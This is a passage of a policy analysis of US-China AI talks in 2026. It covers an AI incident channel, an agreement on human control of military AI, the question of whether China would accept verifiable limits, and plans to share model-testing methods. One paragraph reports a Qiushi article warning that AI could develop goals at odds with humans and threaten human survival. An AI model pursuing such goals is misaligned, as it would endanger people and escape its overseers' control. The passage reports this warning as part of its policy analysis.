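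The same history can therefore justify near certainty that China won't follow, or only mild pessimism, depending on how much the cases overlap. If each case were three times as likely instead of twice, the chance that China follows would fall to 0.4 per cent if the cases are independent and 25 per cent if they form one pattern. In every version, China probably doesn't follow. None of these estimates covers an offer of trade or a treaty with inspections, which changed China's behaviour in cases that this count omits or gives little weight.

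### The AI dialogue of 2026 as an early test

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's Commerce Ministry as saying it took place within their trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another exchange in November.

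Neither side offered to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The dialogue can therefore show only what kind of agreement China accepts when nobody is slowing down.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares this with the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke only of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report,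 points out that it is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

A government afraid of being locked in would accept this kind of promise, since it doesn't have to freeze or reveal anything. The US government was no keener on binding rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed worldwide regulation at the same summit where Xi asked for cooperation.

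Beijing agreed to the incident channel at the first dialogue, which is slightly surprising because China's arms control tradition, as Wu describes it, gives risk reduction a low priority. China has also kept AI talks separate from its disputes so far. It suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, but five days after the United States restricted rented computing on 19 November, it extended its suspension of the minerals ban. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so it could end when the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

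Some Chinese statements about the danger of AI have become stronger. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes an article published in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, a few days before the Shenzhen summit. The article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. If Xi and his colleagues came to believe this, they would have a reason to prefer joint restraint to racing. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and the Chinese company Z.AI (Zhipu) says it wants its next model to train itself entirely.

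The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The article also quotes Kyle Chan, who called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sharing test methods would reveal more than an incident channel does. If China shares them in detail, fear of exposure is a weaker obstacle in AI than it has been for nuclear weapons, and limits that both sides can check become a little more plausible.
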